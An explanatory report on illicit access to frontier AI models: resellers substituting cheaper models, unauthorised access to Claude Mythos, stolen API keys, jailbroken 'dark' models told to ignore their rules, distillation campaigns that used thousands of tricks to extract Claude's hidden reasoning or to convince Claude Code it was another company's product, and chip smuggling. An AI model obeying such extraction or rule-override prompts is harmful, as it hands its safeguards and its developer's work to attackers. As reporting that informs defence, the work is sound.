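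Still, 11 out of 24 probably overstates the cheating. In four of those cases the match was to a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered, which a cheating seller would have little reason to supply. The model identified as GLM-4-9B also scored only 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, though a model that small should do far worse. The fingerprinting test was right 96% of the time on models the researchers had set up themselves, but it may be less reliable on services that mix several models or alter the prompts. A later audit, *KBF* (2026), used a different method and flagged 7 of 28 resold models on six platforms, most of them expensive ones. Substitution is evidently common, but a determined buyer can run the same tests and find a seller who delivers the real model.

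### The Mythos case

Some models are restricted everywhere, not just in certain countries. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws, and in April 2026 it gave access to only about 40 companies. On the day of the announcement, a few members of a private online group that looks for unreleased AI models started using it too.

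According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group then guessed where the model was located online, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

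The group gained access to the model but not its weights, despite the word "leaked" in the headline. It reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks, and there is no report that it sold access. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, adds that the company had found no evidence that the activity went beyond that vendor's environment or affected its own systems. The group could still use the model when the story broke. Anthropic does not appear to have published its findings, so it is not publicly known when the group lost access or whether anyone else got in the same way.

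David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group could get in, China already had. This is a guess, but a plausible one. He estimated that thousands of people across the 40 companies had access, and a spy among them would have kept that access secret rather than demonstrate it to a journalist.

### Stolen keys and sales to criminals

Criminals also sell access that someone else is paying for. A company that rents an AI model from a cloud provider identifies itself with an API key, which is essentially a long password. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the company's expense until somebody notices the bill or cancels the key. Programmers often mistakenly leave keys in code that they publish.

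The best-known case is Microsoft's lawsuit against a network it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft says members collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources and used them to access AI services, including Microsoft's own. They then altered what the services could do and resold access, with instructions for producing harmful material such as sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued in December 2024 and obtained a court order to seize a website central to the operation. The seizure disrupted the network but did not make credentials harder to steal. In February 2025, Microsoft named four alleged members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

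The supply of stolen keys has probably grown since then. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP tampered with several widely used programming tools, including LiteLLM, which connects software to many AI providers. The group stole cloud keys from developers' systems and worked with extortion gangs to profit from them, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Google warned that the attack could also have exposed many AI keys. Trellix's *Weaponized AI* (2026) lists stolen API credentials among the goods for sale on criminal forums.

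The security company ReliaQuest reports that criminals now put less effort into building their own models. They buy discounted accounts, prompts that get around a commercial model's safeguards, or subscriptions to "dark" models supposedly made for crime. Some dark models are ordinary ones under another name. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes one that appeared to be xAI's Grok with added instructions to ignore its rules. Sellers' claims are hard to check, and Rapid7 (2026) notes that copycats still use the name WormGPT, although the original's creator shut it down in August 2023.

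The criminal services whose size is known are small. Poison Claude accidentally exposed a page showing 881 users, and a similar service had fewer than 1,000. Their customers can also be cheated. Okta found a seller who charged $40 for an account with an AI video service and lied about what it included.

State-linked hackers use some of the same tools as the transfer stations. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that a China-linked group that targets governments in South and Southeast Asia was pooling Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts with Claude Relay Service, one of the two programs that ran most of the relays Team Cymru found. This can make it hard for a provider to tell spies from students who use the stations.

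### What identity checks and regional blocks achieve

Anthropic has repeatedly tightened its rules on who can use Claude. It already required a foreign phone number and a payment card with a matching billing address. In September 2025 it barred companies that are more than half owned by firms based in unsupported countries, wherever they operate. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that after a further update in November, some users said Anthropic had closed their accounts when they verified them with Chinese passports, while others could still use Claude.

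Sellers have adapted each time. Qian reports that some recruit people in poorer countries to pass the checks in person, while others use AI to fake documents and faces. Resellers have also set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), which relays other outlets' reporting. Large companies may not need a reseller. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* repeats allegations that ByteDance and Ant Financial reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services.

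The checks do raise resellers' costs. Qian mentions an earlier black market where iris scans, collected from people in Cambodia and Kenya for the Worldcoin identity project, sold for under $30 each. If a verified Claude account also cost a reseller $30, one who opened it for $100 of free credit and sold the credit at 10% of its value would lose $20, and would have to charge more than 30% to make a profit. A seller who split a $200 monthly subscription among customers could absorb the cost much more easily. So identity checks may well end the cheapest offers without ending the trade.

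Higher prices deter students and hobbyists first. A hacking group or an intelligence service will pay several times the official price if it has to, so the checks are least effective against the buyers who worry governments most. The checks also put people who sell scans of their faces for a few dollars at risk, because criminals may later use the scans to open bank accounts in their names.

The provider's filters still apply to any request that a proxy station really passes to Claude, so Qian goes too far in writing that the proxy operator, and not the American company, controls how the model runs for these customers. But the provider can no longer tell which requests come from the same person. Someone could therefore split a weapons project into innocent-looking questions and spread them over many accounts, each of which also carries other customers' traffic.

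Providers can also close the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company disrupted every malicious operation it describes from December 2025 to August 2026, though it can describe only the ones the company caught. Qian thinks a banned seller can set up a new proxy within hours. Even so, with each closure the seller loses an account and the customer's work is interrupted, an interruption that someone holding stolen weights would not face.

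### Is there a black market in weights?

Nobody has publicly documented a black market in the weights of closed frontier models. Such weights are not among the goods ReliaQuest lists, and the weights that leaked from Meta and Mistral appeared online for free. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described frontier models as "highly resilient to direct compromise" and said attackers were targeting the software around them instead. Google has an interest in saying so, but its description fits the public record.

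Most criminals have little need for stolen weights, since they can get answers from a cheap account or run an open-weight model privately. The likely buyers are governments and large companies, and a deal with one of them would probably never appear on a forum. A thief would also have trouble selling the same file twice, because the first buyer could pass on copies.

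## Can a rival copy a model by questioning it?

A company that cannot get a model's weights can still use distillation to build an imitation. How far the imitation falls short of the original is disputed. American agencies say six Chinese companies have built their whole strategy on distillation, while some researchers think those companies owe their progress mainly to their own engineers.

### How distillation works

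A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), used a large "teacher" model's output probabilities to train a smaller "student". In its basic form, the training adjusts the student's weights to make this number as small as possible:

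loss = −(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + p₃ log q₃ + …)

Here p₁ is the teacher's probability for the first option, q₁ is the student's probability for the same option, and so on. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. A student that gives them 50%, 40% and 10% has a loss of 0.74, using natural logarithms. If it matched the teacher exactly, its loss would be 0.38. The student learns from this one example that Canberra is the likely answer and that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne.

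A developer can do this with its own models, but an outsider usually sees only the text. The outsider reads "Canberra" and trains the student to make that word more likely. If the teacher gives Melbourne a 2% probability, the outsider would have to ask about 50 times to see that answer once. Each reply therefore carries much less information than the full set of probabilities, so the outsider needs more replies. Text has the advantage of working even if the two models divide words into tokens differently.

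The outsider writes a large set of prompts that exercise the skills it wants, sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. It throws out the bad replies (for code, it can run the program and see whether it works) and trains its own model, the student, on the remaining prompts and replies. Then it tests the student, finds the weak spots and collects more replies from the teacher to address them. The student has to be a capable language model already, because the saved replies are far too few to teach it language from scratch.

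A rival can also train its own model by having the target model grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that DeepSeek could reward its own model for good ones. A model trained this way improves through its own attempts and doesn't have to imitate Claude's wording.

### Why reasoning and agent records are worth most

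A model trained only on the final answers to mathematics problems can memorise them without getting any better at new problems. The reasoning behind an answer shows how to break a problem up, check a step and abandon an approach that isn't working, and a model trained on many such examples can learn the method. Anthropic argues that the benefit of copying therefore extends well beyond the subjects of the copied conversations. In its own research, distilled models could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the conversations had contained little about either.

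Records of agents at work are valuable for a similar reason. An agent that fixes a software bug may open dozens of files, run commands, read error messages and try several repairs before one works. People publish the finished code but rarely the failed attempts, so the web has few such records, and paying experts to write them is expensive. All three companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026 targeted reasoning or tool use.

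For this reason, several providers now show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, and distillers look for ways to get the rest. Anthropic says one laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick to extract its reasoning. Most failed, but the laboratory used the few that worked in a larger campaign. According to *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026), researchers at Xint reported in October 2026 a flaw that had let them move reasoning traces between OpenAI models, which could make distillation cheaper.

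### What Anthropic says it caught

In a February report, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude more than 16 million requests and collect its replies. Anthropic says it traced the traffic through internet addresses and the data attached to each request. In Moonshot's case, that data matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax while the company was still collecting replies. When Anthropic released a new model during that period, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

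DeepSeek's campaign was by far the smallest, but it included some of the oddest requests. Its staff had Claude write harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer users away from censored subjects.

In June, Anthropic wrote to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, accusing operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). According to the letter, the campaign involved more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

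That comes to about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or 26 a day. A programmer working with a coding agent can easily send more than that in a morning. Some accounts must have been busier than the average, since Anthropic closes accounts and few would have lasted the whole period, but an account that sent 1,150 exchanges in ten days would still have averaged only 115 a day. A provider that looked at these accounts one by one would probably see nothing wrong. Anthropic says the sign of copying is a pattern across accounts, in which hundreds of accounts acting together send tens of thousands of variations on one request, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

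The figures Anthropic published in September look less ordinary. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through just over 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds, day and night.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
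| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai abroad) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count given |

The table is weak evidence of how fast distillation has grown, because its figures cover different periods and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the traffic. Alibaba's 151 million also overlaps with the 28.8 million in the June letter.

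Some of the September traffic came from people who did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic reports that Moonshot forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them the replies as if they came from its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. DeepSeek did the same to some customers who used outside coding tools. Such requests are hard to tell from ordinary use because real customers wrote them for their own purposes.

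Some of the forwarded requests contained secrets. Anthropic says that one Moonshot customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance data about a single person, and that DeepSeek passed on working passwords for a Russian government database. If Chinese and Russian officials believe this, they have their own reasons to dislike the forwarding of requests.

Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors, who got them from middlemen that logged their users' traffic. This is better evidence that some middlemen sell their logs than talk among Chinese developers is. Anthropic says MiniMax went further and set up a proxy service through a shell company. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own.

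Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic has not published the underlying data. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports tighter limits on chip sales to China. But OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot on 30 September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

### The advisory of September 2026

The NSA, CISA and the FBI backed the accusations on 8 September 2026 in joint advisory AA26-251A, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a detailed account. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Moonshot alone drew on 18 American models, according to CyberScoop's *Feds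 accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

Besides using transfer stations, the companies sent requests through cloud providers and through aggregators that strip out identifying data. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the companies' software switched automatically to another route if a provider blocked one. StepFun pooled its employees' accounts and spread the work among them. MiniMax tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

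It is unclear how much of this the agencies discovered themselves. The advisory says that MiniMax switched to a new model within 24 hours and that DeepSeek asked a model to narrate the reasoning behind a finished answer, but Anthropic had published both details in February. The advisory therefore shouldn't count as fully independent confirmation of Anthropic's account, though the agencies presumably got their information about the other American models elsewhere.

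The agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". That is a much weaker charge than saying the government directed them, and SecureWorld notes that the agencies offered no direct evidence even of awareness. CyberScoop goes further than the agencies, describing the practice as "tacitly encouraged" by leaders in Beijing. The extent of Beijing's involvement would matter a good deal to a government deciding whether to punish a company or a state.

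The agencies say that DeepSeek used distillation to train its V3 and R1 models, and they list Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the sources. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before any of those three models came out. The list makes sense only if the agencies are including later versions of V3 and R1.

This weakens the agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 for about $5.6 million. They call the figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure is incomplete, as DeepSeek said it covered only the final training run, not the earlier research. But of the models on the list, only the GPT-4 versions were available early enough to have helped with the original V3, and the agencies don't estimate what that help was worth.

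### How much does the copier gain?

The agencies say that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. The White House made a more modest claim in April. In a memo reported by ASIS International, a security professionals' body, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that unauthorised copies do not reproduce the original's full performance, but let foreign companies release products that appear comparable on select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. He also argued that AI capabilities built this way rest on "fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

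The two statements are compatible, since a company could rely entirely on distillation and still end up with an inferior model. But if Kratsios is right about the results, a Chinese model that rivals an American one must owe much of its performance to something other than distillation.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues tested distillation by training small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The imitations picked up ChatGPT's confident style, and human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the training closed little of the gap between the small models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training examples covered well.

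Later experiments that used written reasoning had far better results. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model from Alibaba on just 1,000 problems with reasoning from Google's Gemini. Its score rose from 8 to 15 on a 30-question mathematics competition. When DeepSeek released its R1 model, it also trained another 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning from R1. That model scored 72.6% on the same competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained the Alibaba model by trial and error, without R1's examples, it reached only 47%.

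A thousand examples can help a model make better use of mathematics it already learned from a vast amount of other text, but they cannot teach it the mathematics itself. This probably explains why the early imitations did so badly on facts while the later ones did so well on reasoning, and it suggests that distillation works best for a company that has already built a good model by other means.

These experiments don't show how much the six companies gained. The student models were small, and competition mathematics is unusually well defined. A large model that is already close to its teacher has less to gain. The accused companies could measure the gain by training the same large model twice with the same compute, once with the distilled data and once without, but they have no reason to publish the result. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than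 the campaigns collected, but it gives no figures.

Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment, so the volumes are large enough to matter. But they are small compared with the data used in the first stage of training. If each exchange averaged 2,000 tokens (an illustrative figure), the total would be about 300 billion tokens, while a leading model's first stage uses ten trillion or more. The companies had to get the rest of their data, and the chips to train on it, some other way.

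A shortage of chips has held back at least one of them, DeepSeek. The legal and security publication Lawfare reports that the company's V4 model came out late because DeepSeek tried and failed to train it on Huawei chips before going back to Nvidia's. A Chinese technology blogger attributed the model's inability to handle images to limits on computing power and cash. If copied answers could replace compute, these limits should have hurt DeepSeek less. Anthropic says only that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on extraction, which is a weaker claim than the agencies', and that large-scale distillation itself needs advanced chips.

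Some of what makes a model good is also hard to learn by questioning it. A model's answers do not show how its developer kept thousands of chips working together, or how to design a cheaper architecture. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Several researchers objected that the White House had shown no evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Those innovations do not rule out distillation, since a company can design its own architecture and still train the model on another model's answers.

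Chinese officials reject the charges but say little about the details. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. The agencies also accept that the technique is legitimate, so defending it does not answer their charges, and the ministry's reported reply does not address the fraudulent accounts. Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026) reports that in July Beijing had accused American companies of doing the same with Chinese examples. None of the six companies responded to The Next Web's request for comment on the advisory.

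The Global Times also quoted an expert, Tian Feng, who called Anthropic's charge against Alibaba an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

On this evidence, distillation has probably saved the Chinese companies a good deal of time and money in teaching their models to reason and to work as agents. It is much less clear that distillation accounts for most of what their models can do. It may be "core" in terms of the effort the companies put into it, but the agencies have not shown that it is core to the results.

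A modest gain could still matter if it came at the right moment. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American models they distill, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. MiniMax says that one of its models helped with its own training. A company that copied enough to automate some of its research could keep improving after it lost access to the model it had copied. The argument depends on how useful an imperfect copy is for research, which nobody outside the companies has measured.

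### Can providers stop it?

According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies advised American developers to improve their detection of distillation, change the responses that suspects receive, and share intelligence with one another. For detection, the agencies suggested looking for new accounts that hit their usage limit immediately and groups of accounts that act in sync.

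The second recommendation, the controversial one, is that a provider should subtly alter its answers to suspected distillers without telling them. It might give shallower reasoning, take a different but correct route to the answer, or vary the style. SecureWorld explains that the change is kept secret because a distiller who knew about it could switch to another account. The agencies do want providers to tell safety researchers about such changes.

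A detector could wrongly flag many honest customers, because distillers are rare. As an invented example, suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of honest customers. It would flag 22,500 distillers and almost 100,000 honest customers, so about four in five flagged accounts would be innocent. A detector that looks at whole networks of accounts might do much better. Honest customers can complain if the provider closes their accounts by mistake, but they may never find out if it secretly gives them worse answers instead. A company testing models for safety could then publish wrong results without knowing it.

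Anthropic has also taken measures that apply to every customer, so it doesn't have to identify who is copying the model. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning before it replies, rather than the full reasoning, which makes transcripts less useful for training another model. This also gives honest customers less to check, though they know they are seeing a summary.

Safeguards built for other purposes can also hinder copying. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable and gave up because Fable's filters against cyber misuse spoiled the results. Zhipu's staff then moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's leading model because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. A distiller can go to whichever provider guards a skill least, which is the best argument for the agencies' third recommendation. But following it would require competing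 companies to tell each other about their customers and their weaknesses, and the agencies did not say who would organise this or what legal protection the companies would have.

Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which the general public cannot use. But a developer that withholds a model from the public gives up much of the income that would pay for building it.

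## How do embargoed AI chips reach forbidden buyers?

A thief who has copied a frontier model still needs chips to run it, and a company that distils one needs chips to train the imitation. Governments have a better chance of controlling chips than any other part of AI. A thief can send model weights across a border as a file, but one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that developers use for frontier models, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. Because officials can count chips, some strategists compare them with enriched uranium.

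Chinese companies have obtained large numbers of chips that the United States does not allow them to buy. Smugglers bring some into China. Many others stay in foreign data centres, and Chinese companies rent them over the internet. This renting was generally legal until November 2026.

### What the rules forbid

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China, and it normally refuses. Nvidia responded with a weaker chip, the H20, that stayed within the limits. Chinese customers had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s by April 2025, when the US Commerce Department restricted that chip too. The United States lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports.

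In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of a stronger chip, the H200, but few have arrived. Erich Grunewald, an analyst who has studied chip smuggling for several years, puts the number at about 40,000 (Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

Until November 2026, the rules restricted where a chip went and who owned it, but not who used it. An investment manager told the news agency AFP that chips could sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in", according to eNCA's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026). The stricter rule that followed covers both rental and shipments to five more countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

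| Transaction | US position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's most powerful chips to China | Needs a licence, which the government refuses by default |
| H200 chips to China | Allowed under licence since December 2025 |
| Chips for a foreign data centre that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies | Needs a licence since November 2026 |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Needs a licence since November 2026, unless the buyer or its parent company is based in the United States |
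| Sale inside the United States to a Chinese-owned company | Legal |

Morrison Foerster says the rule took effect on 19 November. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay. But AFP found in early December that the restrictions had already largely cut Chinese laboratories off from newer chips.

The last row of the table is an odd gap in the export rules. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) points out that Chinese companies operating in America can buy chips there that nobody may legally ship to them in China. In November, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two Chinese-owned buyers.

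### How smugglers move the chips

Large-scale smuggling usually starts with a company in a third country that claims it will use the chips itself. It orders servers containing the chips, signs a statement that they are not going to China, and then sends them there. Grunewald notes that in most of the known cases, a little-known company orders far more chips than it has a clear use for and still receives them.

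In a March 2026 case, prosecutors accused three men of trying to send chips to China through Thailand. Kozlowskyj reports that the men had ordered 750 servers, worth about $170 million, and signed false certificates about the servers' destination. Smugglers can also take servers apart. The Information reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had developed a model on thousands of chips from servers dismantled abroad.

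Once a chip is in China, selling it breaks no Chinese law, so dealers can advertise. American newspapers found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Resale prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Chips can change hands several times. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents that trace one set of banned Nvidia servers from an online liquor seller's subsidiary to a drone distributor, which rents them to Moonshot AI. Moonshot disputes the documents.

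Universities buy restricted chips in much smaller quantities. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 in *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million, often as one item in a much larger order. The sellers were often regional dealers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. One buyer, a state telecommunications institute, got four A100 chips, which the United States has restricted since 2022.

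These contracts are good evidence that public institutions buy restricted chips fairly openly. They provide little evidence about scale, since 56 chips would fit in a single room. A contract between two Chinese parties also does not show how or when the chips entered the country, and some may have arrived before the ban.

### The Super Micro and Megaspeed case

The largest prosecution so far involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice-president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. Sun pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to break the export laws. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. The account that follows is what prosecutors allege,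 and no jury has yet tested it.

According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers as if they were for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to Taiwan, and from there they went to the company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025.

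Super Micro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, so the conspirators allegedly filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. They used the replicas for Super Micro's August 2025 audit and again for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas and their boxes.

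On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth man to the case, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, and for the first time tied the scheme to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. The Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the men diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly paid for the servers, arranged their shipment, and used his own companies to hide who was buying.

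According to the indictment, as reported in Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), Super Micro's compliance team put a hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025, and Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

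Prosecutors say that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, and that the customers included a conglomerate with ties to the Chinese military. Neither link proves that the chips served a military purpose, but both would alarm a government worried about military use.

Shao, like Chang, is a fugitive. The charges carry a combined maximum of 30 years in prison (Scribner, 2026: *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, Megaspeed or Nvidia. Super Micro blamed "three rogue individuals" and said it had blocked Megaspeed since February 2025 (The Straits Times, 2026: *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*). Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has denied smuggling chips.

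Megaspeed first came under suspicion over a different set of chips. The company reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of them, but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but hasn't said how many were there. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers.

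The December indictment doesn't establish what happened to those 50,000 chips. It concerns servers from Super Micro, while earlier reporting suggested that Megaspeed bought directly from Nvidia and from a different server maker.

The case has also damaged Nvidia's credibility as a witness. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) recounts that on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee he believed smuggling was happening, though he said Nvidia had no evidence against Megaspeed. The Justice Department says it has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

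### Renting chips abroad

Most of what Megaspeed is known to have done was probably legal at the time. It put Nvidia servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The old rules allowed this if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent company was based in China.

Megaspeed was closely tied to China. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. When reporters from *The New York Times* visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in 2025, they found two employees and heard that most of the directors were based in China. If Alibaba effectively controlled the chips, the rental may have been unlawful even under the old rules, but officials would have had to prove that control.

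A rented chip can train a model as well as a smuggled one, but renting is less secure for the customer. The data centre's owner or the local government can end the arrangement, and a customer who wanted to run stolen weights would have to put them on someone else's machines. Washington can also disrupt a rental once it has begun more easily than it can get a smuggled chip back from Shenzhen. For example, it can threaten to stop supplying a data centre in Malaysia that keeps its Chinese customers.

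The new rule relies on that threat. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule aims to bring controls on remote use into line with those on physical shipments. BIS will now have to work out who a data centre's real customers are. A Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary or shell company, as some do to get access to Claude, or split its work among several data centres so that none appears to provide a "significant" amount.

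### How many chips have reached China?

The most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling is in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. It estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. A newer, stronger chip counts as more than one H100. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

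Epoch's numbers imply that China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a third of China's AI compute at the central estimate, about a fifth at the low end of the range, and well over half at the high end.

Epoch made its estimate in two ways. First, it added up the chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and press investigations, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and raised it for undetected smuggling. Second, it estimated how many dealers were selling smuggled chips in China and multiplied by how many each sold. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This second method came from an earlier estimate by Grunewald and Tim Fist for the think tank CNAS. Epoch ran both calculations many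 times with randomly chosen values for the uncertain numbers, then blended the results.

| Method | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion from lawful supply | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Blend of the two | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The real uncertainty is probably wider than the last row suggests. The blended estimate looks more certain than either of the two estimates in it, partly because averaging tends to cancel out their errors. That works properly only if the errors are independent, and the two methods draw on some of the same press investigations.

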